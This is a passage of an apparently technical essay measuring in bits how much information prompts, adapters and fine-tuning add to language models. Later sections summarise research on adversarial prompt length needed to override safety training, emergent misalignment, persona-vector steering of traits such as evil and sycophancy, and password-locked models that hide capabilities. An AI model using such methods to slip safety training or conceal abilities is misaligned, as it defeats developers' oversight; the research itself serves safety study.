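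| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 52.0 | 51.3 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 54.9 | 48.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA raised scores by an average of 9.6 points with Qwen3 8B and 12.2 with GPT-4.1 Mini. More than 80% of Qwen3 8B's total gain came from HotpotQA, HoVer and PUPA, where the model is one part of a larger system. For HotpotQA, the starting prompt for writing the second search query was a single line that named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini is about 400 words long. It includes, for example, the fact that the first search already used the original question, and an instruction to look for documents still missing. Much of the added text describes the system, so the new prompt gave the model information about its task as well as eliciting what it could already do. GRPO did better than GEPA on AIME, where a description of the system helps less.

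GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation. It found its best prompts after learning from 79 to 737 training rollouts. By comparison, Kulkarni and colleagues used about 123,000 solutions in a complete search for at most a few adapter numbers.

GEPA's selection steps can't have supplied most of the bits in a 400-word prompt, which takes roughly 3,000 bits at the rate for literary text. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) reports 30 full validations for GEPA, and choosing among 30 candidates supplies at most 4.9 bits. Each decision to keep or discard a rewrite adds at most one more bit. The rest must come from the written feedback and from what the rewriting model had already learned about language and similar tasks. A trained advisor would also have done much of its searching before writing any advice.

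The prompts GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B also worked unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average by 9.0 points. This fits the idea that they mainly describe the task, since a string that exploited one model's quirks would be less likely to work on another.

### Prompt search on newer models

Independent tests in 2026 found smaller and less consistent gains. Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA on two open reasoning models. On 250 problems from MATH-500, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. They attribute DeepSeek's gain mainly to more complete and properly formatted answers, while Qwen's appears to come from more correct answers.

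Neither model improved on HotpotQA, and for Qwen the prompt search returned its starting prompt. This doesn't contradict the large gain that Agrawal and colleagues reported. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that contained the answer, so there was no multi-step search system to describe in the prompt.

Prompt search optimizes only what the score measures. Han and Kim (2026) ran GEPA and two other optimizers on HotpotQA in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* and raised exact-match accuracy by 21 to 34 points. The new prompts made the model reason before giving its answer in the required format. With a limit of 200 tokens, 14% to 47% of responses ended before any answer appeared. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens removed these failures and increased accuracy further.

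The strongest models may have little left to gain from prompt optimization. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested six optimizers on eight models with chess puzzles, and none raised GPT-5.6's average score. The 141 optimization runs and the baseline tests cost about $800 in total, less than $6 per run, so price isn't the main obstacle. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no gains from four families of optimizer on strong reasoning models, and three of its five unconstrained runs produced much worse prompts. Both results concern particular tasks and search methods, and a better prompt could exist that these searches missed.

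## Converting parameters and tokens into bits

A thirteen-number adapter, a soft-prompt vector and a ten-token instruction are all small changes, but they are measured in different units. Converting them to bits makes their sizes comparable. The conversion depends on how precise each number has to be and on what else the receiver needs in order to use the change. Careless assumptions about either can make the total almost arbitrarily small.

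### One number that encodes a dataset

Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a formula with a single adjustable number, α, that can fit any list of data:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α).

Setting x to 0, 1, 2 and so on produces the data points in order, and the constant τ sets the accuracy. Changing only α makes the same formula produce drawings of animals, small color images or audio of a voice saying "Hello world".

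A simpler version in the same paper shows how this works. It writes each data point as a binary fraction with τ digits, then joins all the digits into one long fraction. With two digits each, the points 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5 are 11, 01 and 10. Joined, they make 0.110110, which is 0.84375 in decimal. Doubling a binary fraction moves its digits one place to the left, so multiplying by 4 and dropping the whole-number part removes the first data point. 4 × 0.84375 = 3.375, which leaves 0.375, or 0.0110 in binary. The first two digits after the point are 01, the second data point. Multiplying by 4 again gives 1.5, which leaves 0.5, the third.

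The number α takes as many bits as the data it encodes. For 1,000 data points at 8 bits each, Boué calculates that α needs about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits. A 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 values, so its α would need 24,576 bits at the same accuracy. The formula doesn't compress the data or find any pattern in it, so it can't predict the next point. Boué concludes that the number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's complexity, and favors measures based on the length of a full description.

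### Precision, seeds and code

A trained number only has to be accurate enough for the model to behave as intended. Suppose it lies between −1 and 1 and an error of 0.01 in either direction does no harm. A hundred evenly spaced values cover the range, so specifying one takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Thirteen such numbers would take 86 bits instead of 208. This tolerance is invented, and the true one could be larger or smaller. Morris and colleagues found an advantage for 32-bit numbers over 16-bit ones. The finished adapter may need the extra precision, or the precision may matter only during training, when 16-bit rounding can erase small steps. Rounding a finished 32-bit adapter and testing it again would distinguish these explanations.

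The random seed can also carry information. If the sender and receiver agree on a seed before they know the task, it carries no information about the task. But if the sender tries 1,024 seeds and keeps the one that works best, the choice supplies up to ten more bits. In principle, a sender could train no numbers and only search for a seed that works well, and that seed would be the whole description.

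The receiver also needs code that turns the message into a change in the model. Boué's simpler decoder is one line of Python, although it relies on a library for arithmetic on numbers with thousands of digits. Code can hide information just as a long number can. If the decoder already contains 1,024 finished adapters, ten bits are enough to select one. Leaving the decoder out of the bit count is fair only if the decoder existed before anyone chose the task and was not designed for that task.

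### Four small changes in the same unit

The table converts four of the small changes from earlier sections:

| Change | Model and task | Calculation | Bits | Left out of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 13 × 16 | 208 | Adapter code, seed, signs of the model's directions |
| Random subspace | RoBERTa-Large, recognizing paraphrases | 200 × 32 | 6,400 | Seed, code for the random map |
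| Soft prompt, one vector | T5-XXL, language understanding | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 | Code that inserts the vector |
| Text prompt, ten tokens | Any model with a vocabulary of about 128,000 | 10 × 17 | about 170 | Where the message ends, any fixed text around it |

All four rows also leave out the model itself and the search for the message. The count of 200 numbers is rounded from the 207 that Aghajanyan and colleagues measured. They think the true intrinsic dimension is probably much lower, because random directions are a crude choice.

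These figures can't be used to rank the four methods, because the models and the standards of success differ. The models vary in size and age, and larger models tend to need fewer trained numbers. The paraphrase figure is for reaching 90% of full performance, while the adapter figure is for a gain in mathematics that may be partly or wholly an effect of how the tests were run. Lester and colleagues report only that a single vector, trained separately for each task, gave strong results on T5-XXL. The text row has no task or score. It gives the number of bits needed to write down any ten tokens, whether or not they do anything useful.

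The soft-prompt figure is probably the most inflated. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* measured how much of a vector's storage is usable. It compared how many bits each text takes to encode under the model with and without a vector trained to reproduce that text. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector saved an average of 4,866 bits on passages from old books, about 7% of the 65,536 bits the vector occupies.

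Random words gave nearly the same saving, 4,541 bits, although one vector could store at most 792 tokens of them, compared with 1,568 tokens from books. The vector's capacity therefore depends on how much information the text contains rather than on its length. The old books might have been in the model's training data, but fan fiction published after the model's release gave a similar saving of 4,769 bits. If T5-XXL is similar, its single vector could deliver about 5,000 bits, close to the figure in the subspace row.

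### Task complexity

A fair comparison needs the same model, task and score for every method, and has to count everything the receiver doesn't already have. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do this by measuring whole programs. They define a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, the probability of each input, and a rule that scores each output. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The task complexity at score δ, given a model with weights θ, is

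C(T at δ | θ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

For GSM8K at 90%, this is the length of the shortest program that uses the model to solve 90% of such problems. C(T at δ) is the same quantity for programs without access to a model, and the difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task. If the task has a single input and accepts only one exact output, task complexity becomes ordinary Kolmogorov complexity.

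Raising the target score never lowers the complexity, so each task has a curve of complexity against score rather than a single number. Vergara-Browne and colleagues introduced the measure to formalize the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining.

In practice, they count the bits in a Python script and in any data or weights it loads, but not those in Python or its libraries. They acknowledge that someone could abuse this rule by putting the whole solution in a library and importing it with one line. The most specialized library they used was gptzip, which compresses text with a language model.

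The scripts alone take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits. Counted this way, the thirteen-number adapter would take thousands of bits, nearly all of them for the code that builds and attaches it. Whether to count that code depends on what the receiver already has. An executor that already reads messages needs no new code to read the next one, so the length of the message is the more relevant figure for an advisor's text.

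### Three kinds of program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs of three kinds:

- **Compressed data.** The program contains training examples. It decompresses them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. As in the example of Alice and Bob, the partly trained model compresses each batch before learning from it. The smallest programs of this kind contain 8 examples.
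- **Adapter weights.** The program contains a trained LoRA adapter, at 16 bits per number, and attaches it to the model. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA also learns how much rank and precision each matrix needs.
- **Compressed prompt.** The program contains a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task. It decompresses this text and places it before each question.

Adapter programs are long because even rank-1 LoRA trains thousands of numbers per matrix. Even at four bits each, 8,000 numbers take 32,000 bits. The study didn't test TinyLoRA, which could make adapter programs much shorter.

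The programs that contain text compress it with arithmetic coding. Like Boué's method, this turns a whole text into a single number. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability under the model. It keeps the share of the actual first token, divides that among the possible second tokens, and repeats this until the text ends. Any number in the final interval identifies the text.

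The width of that interval is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, the width is 1/64, and it takes about six bits to specify a number inside it. A receiver with the same model divides the interval the same way and uses the number to recover the tokens. Boué's α is equally long for predictable and unpredictable data, but this number is shorter when the model predicts the text well.

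To save time, Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated the compressed length by summing log₂(1/p) over the tokens. A real coder comes within a few bits of this sum, but decoding works only if the receiver's computer reproduces the model's probabilities closely enough to make the same divisions.

The length of the final program doesn't include the training used to find it. Each mathematics adapter was trained on up to 395,000 examples, none of which count toward the length of its program.

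### What programs of each length achieved

The study used three open models, SmolLM3-3B, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B, mostly as they were at the end of the first stage of pretraining. The main results for these pretrained models were:

| Task | Model | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Olmo3-32B | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| GSM8K | Olmo3-32B | about 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| GSM8K | SmolLM3-3B | about 50 billion | 58.4%, its highest |
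| English-to-French translation | Olmo3-7B | 3,992 | 34.43 BLEU |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | All three | just over 10 million | Each model's highest |

Without help, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. Olmo3-7B started with a BLEU score of 22.63 on translation. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. IFEval checks whether answers obey simple rules, such as using no commas.

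Even the translation program's 3,992 bits are mostly code. If it used the 3,704-bit prompting script, only 288 bits were left for the prompt. At the rate Kolmogorov reported for literary text, that is enough for 200 to 320 characters, or roughly one sentence and its translation. One sentence pair is too little to teach a model French, so the prompt must mainly have shown Olmo3-7B that it should translate and what the answer should look like.

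Further gains took far more bits. On GSM8K, raising accuracy from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program about 275 times as long, and even the longest programs scored little higher. Prompts generally worked best at the shortest program lengths, compressed data at middle lengths, and adapters or complete sets of new weights at the longest. Retraining only the final layer of Olmo3-7B gave programs that were neither short nor accurate.

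All these lengths are upper bounds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten the programs by combining two methods. The combined program stored a few batches of training data, along with trained multipliers that controlled how strongly each batch changed each layer. This didn't improve on the earlier results, and they can't tell whether the programs were already close to the shortest possible or the combined method was poor. The lengths of stored weights can be reduced, since an ordinary zip program made the models' weight files about 20% smaller.

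### One bit per weight

Another way to measure what fine-tuning adds is to compress the change in the weights. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, subtract each pretrained weight matrix from its fine-tuned version. They keep only the sign of each difference, which takes one bit, and replace all the sizes in a matrix with a single number α:

new weights = pretrained weights + α × (signs of the differences).

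α starts as the average size of the differences in that matrix. A training run of 200 steps then adjusts the values of α so that the compressed model's outputs match those of the fine-tuned model.

For Llama 2-7B Chat, this reduced 13.48 gigabytes of weights to a change of 1.24 gigabytes. That is about 1.5 bits per weight rather than one, because the method leaves the embedding table and output layer uncompressed. The compressed model lost little on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, but more on GSM8K:

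| Version of Llama 2-7B | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 38.96 | 13.57 |
| Fine-tuned (Chat) | 45.32 | 22.74 |
| Pretrained plus compressed change | 44.95 | 20.24 |

The compressed change kept 94% of the improvement on TruthfulQA and 73% of the improvement on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues also tried a low-rank approximation that uses about the same amount of memory. It scored 11.83 on GSM8K, below the pretrained model's score, so how much improvement a given number of bits can preserve depends greatly on what they encode.

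Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that one bit per weight is a poor upper bound on the information that fine-tuning adds. Their largest training set, for GSM8K, takes about 30 million bits, while their smallest model has 3 billion weights. Storing the change to that model at one bit per weight would therefore take a hundred times as many bits as storing the training data, even though a receiver with the pretrained model could reproduce the change by repeating the training on that data.

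The objection is sound if the goal is the shortest description, though the factor of one hundred applies only to that training set and model. Liu and colleagues instead wanted one server to hold a pretrained model and switch quickly among many fine-tuned versions, which would be impractical if each switch meant repeating the training. Levin's measure also counts running time, but this would hardly change the comparison of lengths, since multiplying the time by a trillion adds only 40 bits.

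The same objection applies to one of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results. SmolLM3 reached its highest GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 50 billion bits. Three billion weights at 16 bits each come to about 48 billion bits, so that program almost certainly stored a complete set of retrained weights. The retraining used the 30 million bits of GSM8K training data. A program containing that data and the right training settings should be able to rebuild the weights if the training is exactly repeatable, and it would be less than a thousandth as long. The data programs in the study did not reach the same score, perhaps because they used different learning rates. The 50 billion bits are therefore a very poor estimate of how much information SmolLM3 needed to reach that score.

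### Pretraining, post-training and program length

To see how training changes these curves, Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared randomly initialized, pretrained and post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B. Pretraining made high scores possible. The best program for Olmo3-7B scored 1.1% on GSM8K with random weights and 67.6% with pretrained ones. On IFEval, the best score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%, so even a network that starts with no knowledge of language can satisfy about a quarter of IFEval's rules.

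The pretrained models needed long programs to reach those scores. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits for its best result on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, and programs of 100,000 bits scored far lower. After post-training, making a program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. Post-training also raised the best scores, and SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

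Post-training may have shortened the programs by putting some of the information they would otherwise carry into the weights. Both models' post-training data included material based on GSM8K's training problems and IFEval's rules, so the post-trained models already had information that a pretrained model has to get from the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect, and they ran the comparison on two more tasks to help separate the explanations. The post-trained models had also gone through a middle stage of training, which included 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3. If the pretrained versions came from before that stage, as in most of the study, the effect can't be attributed to post-training alone.

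A capable executor would normally be a post-trained model, so the curves for post-trained models are more relevant to an advisor. They show that such a model needs very little extra information to do well on GSM8K or IFEval. But a message can add little to a model that already does the task well, and these experiments didn't test whether a message of the same length could make the model do something else.

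## Why a short message can be enough

A model trained on trillions of tokens can continue most openings in many ways, for instance as a textbook, a joke or a list of prices. Short prompts may work because pretraining produces something like a weighted mixture of these ways of continuing a text, and a prompt changes the weights. If so, the message only has to select a behavior that the model can already carry out.

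### Odds and evidence

Suppose a model's distribution over texts has two components. Component B shows a certain behavior and has a small weight α. Everything else has the weight 1 − α, so the prior odds of B are α/(1 − α). Once the model has read a prompt, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log [P(prompt | B) / P(prompt | everything else)].

The last term, the log likelihood ratio, is the prompt's evidence for B, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. A token that is 16 times as probable in texts from B as in other texts adds four bits of evidence.

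If the prior odds are 2⁻²⁰, or about one to a million, and every token adds four bits, the odds change like this:

| Tokens read | Odds of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,048,576 | about one in a million |
| 4 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 8 | 4,096 to 1 | 99.98% |

The evidence grows steadily with each token, but almost all of the visible change in behavior comes between the fourth and sixth tokens. Someone who tested only three-token prompts would conclude that prompting could not produce the behavior.

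A prompt can't supply more bits of evidence than its code length. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B after the prompt is α × P(prompt | B) / P(prompt), which is at most α / P(prompt). Raising the probability of B from one in a million to one half therefore takes a prompt whose probability under the model is at most about 2⁻¹⁹, which means a code length of at least about 19 bits. This is close to the 20 bits the librarians needed to pick one book out of a million. Most prompts need more than 19 bits, because many of their bits encode the topic or the wording and don't distinguish B from the alternatives.

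### Learning a task from examples

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a mixture of this kind to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. One of the paper's prompts states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Short biographies usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the kind of document from the first sentences, and it can make the same inference from the prompt.

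The prompt is still an odd document, because no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each example is evidence for the right kind of document, which Xie and colleagues call the concept, but each jump between examples may be evidence against it. They prove that if the evidence for the right concept outweighs the evidence against it in comparison with every rival concept, the rivals' weights shrink exponentially as examples are added, and the model's answers become as accurate as any predictor's could be. Longer examples help because they contain more ordinary text per jump.

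The proof assumes that documents come from hidden Markov models, which are simple processes that move between unseen states and produce a token at each step. It also assumes that the language model has learned the distribution of these documents exactly and that the prompt's concept was part of the mixture.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about ten million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When the training text came from only one concept, extra examples didn't help, which suggests the variety of concepts matters. Examples also didn't help when the prompts came from concepts outside the original five.

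### Targets that a prompt can and can't reach

Genewein and colleagues describe this limit more generally. A network trained to predict sequences from many tasks approaches a Bayesian predictor, which weights each task by how well it explains the sequence so far. If the target is a single task with nonzero weight in pretraining, some prompt can make the Bayesian predictor nearly optimal for it. The prompt only has to be long enough to concentrate the weight on that task. Prompting may not achieve this when the target is a mixture of several tasks or requires behavior unlike anything in pretraining.

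Their experiments used sequences of coin flips. They trained small networks on coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor for such coins gives heads a probability of

(h + 1) / (n + 2).

The first target was a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. By this formula, a prompt of three tails makes the next prediction exactly 1/5, but if the next flip is a head, the prediction jumps to 2/6, or 33%. A prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads also gives 20%, and one more head raises that only to 20.8%. Both prompts produce the correct first prediction, but later flips change it less after the long one. Similarly, an advisor's short message could work at first but lose its effect sooner than a long one as the executor reads many files and error messages.

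Genewein and colleagues tried every possible prompt of six flips, and none made the networks optimal for this coin. A soft prompt of six vectors did make them optimal, which fits the earlier finding that a vector can carry far more information than a token.

The second target was a pair of coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, with each sequence equally likely to come from either. The best strategy is to settle on one of the two coins after a few flips. No prompt achieved this, not even a soft prompt of 25 vectors. Training all the weights did, and so did LoRA in the transformer. An ideal predictor that starts with all biases equally likely will have a single peak of plausible biases after any series of flips, never the two this target requires. Training the weights can replace those starting assumptions, but the network then does worse on its original tasks unless someone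 keeps the old weights.

A large language model has a much richer mixture. Its pretraining text includes descriptions of problems followed by solutions, so a sentence describing the two coins might be enough. Genewein and colleagues examine the extreme case of Solomonoff's predictor, an idealized mixture of every computable distribution. A suitable prompt can make it approximate any of them, but the prompt may have to be very long, and whether a short one could do the same is an open problem. They add that it is hard to say what counts as a new task for a frontier model, because its mixture of tasks is known only implicitly.

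### Prompt length and rare behavior

The example with four bits per token assumed how much evidence a prompt supplies. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, derive the necessary length from properties of the mixture. They give every sentence a score between −1 and 1 for some quality, such as politeness, and make three assumptions:

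1. The model is a mixture in which an ill-behaved component has a weight α greater than zero.
2. When text comes from the ill-behaved component, each new sentence adds on average more than β units of evidence for that component, however much text came before. The units use natural logarithms, so one unit is 1.44 bits.
3. The ill-behaved component has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt.

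Under these assumptions, some prompt brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, for any ε greater than zero. A sufficient length, in sentences, is

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β.

This is the odds formula solved for the length of the adversary's prompt. Safety training that makes the behavior a thousand times rarer adds log 1,000, or 6.9, to the numerator. If β, which Wolf and colleagues call distinguishability, is 10, the adversary needs only 0.7 more sentences. Generating a thousand answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds the same amount. A fixed prompt from the developer can offer more protection, because the guaranteed length of the adversary's prompt grows roughly in proportion to the length of the developer's prompt. Doubling β halves the length that the adversary needs.

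They estimated these quantities for Llama 2 models on two traits, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so copies fine-tuned to show the unwanted behavior served as stand-ins. They estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 per sentence, which means the behavior needed 26 to 43 bits and each sentence supplied 7 to 29. In the agreeableness test on Llama 2 13B Chat, the formula's main term, log(1/α)/β, was about three sentences, and the model's behavior changed after about that many. The default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

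Real models may break each of the assumptions. The first and third require a coherent component that keeps misbehaving whatever comes next. Language models give almost any text some probability, but that doesn't guarantee such a component exists. Training that teaches a model to recover after bad text could remove it, even if single bad sentences remain possible.

The second assumption may fail in conversation. Users often write hostile messages that an assistant answers politely, so a model trained on such exchanges can learn that hostility in the prompt is weak evidence about its own next sentence. The theorem also treats the prompt and the answer as one continuous document, while chat models learn to treat the user's words differently from their own. Llama 2 Chat's behavior still changed even though it had been trained on conversations, so this training doesn't always protect a model.

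The guarantee covers only the next sentence, and its prompts come from the ill-behaved component, which an adversary can't sample directly. Wolf and colleagues suggest scoring larger blocks of text to cover longer outputs, which would change α and β. But the formula gives only an upper bound on prompt length, so a search might find much shorter prompts.

### Broad dispositions and small changes

According to the mixture account, a disposition such as rudeness can be easier to specify than a narrow task, even though it affects nearly everything a model writes. Pretraining includes text by many rude writers, so the component for rudeness may have a large weight.

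Work on emergent misalignment seems to support this. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues then produced the effect with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. A rank-1 adapter on one matrix can only shift that matrix's output along a single fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the input. The adapter still has thousands of trained numbers, so it isn't a small message in bits, but one direction was enough to change answers on many subjects.

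The odds formula may explain this, if fine-tuning works roughly like giving the model more evidence. Suppose one component is reckless about everything and another is reckless only about money, but both predict bad financial advice equally well. The likelihood ratio between them is one, so the training data leaves their relative odds unchanged. If the generally reckless component started with more weight, it still has more after training, and the model becomes reckless on other subjects too.

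The results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. The researchers recorded models' internal activations on the test questions before the narrow training, and from these they could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterward. Something about the outcome was therefore already present in the starting model, though not necessarily a prior weight.

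A replication by Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), *An Emergent Mirage*, shows how easily such experiments can be misread. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice with a rank-1 adapter, then asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each, and reproduced the misalignment. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse it and to protect the model against further risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Some of the apparently easy switch between good and bad advice may therefore have been a switch between long and short answers.

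Persona vectors give a more direct view of dispositions inside a model. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025, in work from Anthropic's fellows program. The method takes a trait described in words, such as sycophancy, and has four steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions under instructions to show the trait, and again under instructions to show its opposite.
2. A second model scores the answers, and the program keeps those that followed their instructions.
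3. For each group, the program averages the model's activations at one layer over the tokens of the answers. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector.
4. To steer the model, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the same layer while the model writes.

A receiver who has the model and the extraction program doesn't need to be sent the thousands of numbers in the vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a description of the trait is enough to extract the vector automatically. The message only has to contain that description, which takes a sentence or two, and a number for the strength.

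In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of these vectors in 17 checkpoints of Olmo3-7B. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the post-trained model, even though the earliest pointed in a different direction from the final ones (cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction). Post-training therefore didn't have to create these dispositions. The study covers only four traits, and while the vector for evil reached its full effect early, the one for humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

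These experiments show that a disposition exists inside the model and that a simple internal change can bring it out. An advisor that only writes text can't add vectors to an executor's activations, so whether a short text can have the same effect depends on how the model has learned to respond to text.

### Wording, order and missing behaviors

If the examples in a prompt were independent pieces of evidence, their log likelihood ratios would add up to the same total in any order. Xie and colleagues tested the same four examples in all 24 possible orders, and accuracy differed by 10% to 40% between orders. Their theory allows for some effect from the jumps between examples, but it doesn't predict one this large. The network in this test had only four layers and predicted its training text less well than the larger ones, so it may have learned the mixture poorly. But GPT-3 also showed order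 effects.

Another test is the martingale property, which every Bayesian predictor must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. If the predictor reads more data drawn from its own forecasts, those forecasts should stay the same on average. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a study that found language models violating this property and concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. The odds formula may still be a useful approximation, but exact predictions from it need checking.

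It is also hard to predict which wording will work best. In the experiments of Kojima and colleagues, "First," worked much better than "Let's think". One can always say afterward that the better phrase had a higher likelihood ratio, but predicting the result would mean measuring the ratio before testing the phrase, which requires access to the components. Wolf and colleagues attempted this by fine-tuning copies of the model to stand in for the components, but those copies may differ from any component of the original.

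The formula also has to account for instructions that look nothing like the behavior they request. "Answer in French" is an English sentence, and on its own it is weak evidence that the text after it will be in French. Such instructions probably work because pretraining includes requests followed by fitting replies, and post-training greatly increases the weight of this pattern. A message can then name a behavior instead of imitating it, and its length depends on how briefly ordinary language can describe the behavior. Even a rare behavior can take only a few words to request if it has a common name.

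A simple list of learned behaviors can't account for new combinations. Petrov and colleagues found that a trained prefix alone could get small transformers to combine two skills they had learned separately. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) also describes experiments in which transformers matched a Bayesian predictor on classes of functions they had not seen in pretraining. The mixture must therefore include ways of combining skills, and no theory yet predicts which combinations a large model can produce. A failed prompt may mean that the behavior is missing, that it needs a longer message, or that nobody has found the right message.

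### How post-training changes the cost

Post-training makes some behaviors so likely that selecting them takes no message. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) used persona vectors to test 53 traits in the post-trained models Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly, steerable if it was weaker but adding its vector increased it, and intractable if the vector had little effect or they couldn't extract one.

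| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models, so an advisor would need no bits to ask for them. Steering had its largest effects on traits that the models' training discourages, such as exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. The boundaries between the groups are rough because they depend on chosen thresholds and on scores from gpt-oss-20b, which was also one of the models tested.

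Other traits become harder to bring out. *PERSONA* (2026) found that self-interest, which conflicts with safety training, barely increased even under strong steering. In Olmo3-7B, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that training on worked examples suppressed only rudeness. The evil and sycophantic dispositions weakened in the next stage, when the model learned from comparisons between better and worse answers.

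Post-training can block one way of bringing out a disposition without removing it from the weights. Zeng and colleagues couldn't extract a vector for evil from gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write the necessary examples. When they extracted one from a fine-tuned variant instead, it brought out the trait in the original model. The remaining refusals appeared in the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

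A lower prior weight raises the number of bits needed but may not lengthen the message. Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times as large in a Llama 2 model trained on human feedback as in the pretrained version. They conjecture that this training makes bad behavior both rarer and easier to distinguish from good behavior. Suppose training lowers α from one in 150 to one in 72 billion, so that log(1/α) rises from 5 to 25, while β rises from 4 to 20. Five times as much evidence is then needed, but each sentence supplies five times as much. By the main term of the formula, 1.25 sentences are enough both before and after training.

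## Saying what to do versus being able to do it

A prompt can make a behavior more likely only if the model can produce it. "Translate this into French" is about four tokens, or 68 bits at 17 bits per token. The prompt is the same length whether the model was pretrained on a lot of French or only on English. Both models can interpret the instruction, but only the first can carry it out. The second may output an apology, or English words with French endings.

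A more detailed request wouldn't help the second model, because it lacks the French vocabulary and grammar. Suppose a dictionary has 20,000 entries, and spelling out each French word takes 20 bits for a reader who doesn't know the language. With these invented figures, the dictionary takes 400,000 bits, almost 6,000 times the request's 68, and it still leaves out the grammar. The 68 bits are the specification length, and the dictionary's bits are part of the capability information.

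*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to separate having an ability from showing it. By its definition, a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it give such answers. If the task is translating single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French-English dictionary, because that would effectively supply the ability.

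The word "reasonable" is vague, but bit counts make it more precise. A 68-bit prompt can't contain a 400,000-bit dictionary, so if the translation succeeds, nearly all the information about French must have come from somewhere else. If the model is working alone, it came from the weights. A model with internet access could also look the words up, so a short message could draw on information that is in neither the message nor the weights.

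Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability "hidden" from a developer if the developer doesn't know any prompt that brings it out. A model that fails at a French translation may therefore still know French.

### Excess description length

Fine-tuning can elicit an ability or teach one, and the final score doesn't show which it did. Two models may both improve from zero to 90% but need very different amounts of information to do so. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* measures this information with the Alice-and-Bob scheme, in which Alice sends Bob only the answers to the training questions and both train identical models on each answer in turn. To keep the models identical, they have to agree on every detail of the training procedure, including the random seed. After the last answer, they can make any number of extra passes through the data without sending more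 bits, because Bob already has all the answers.

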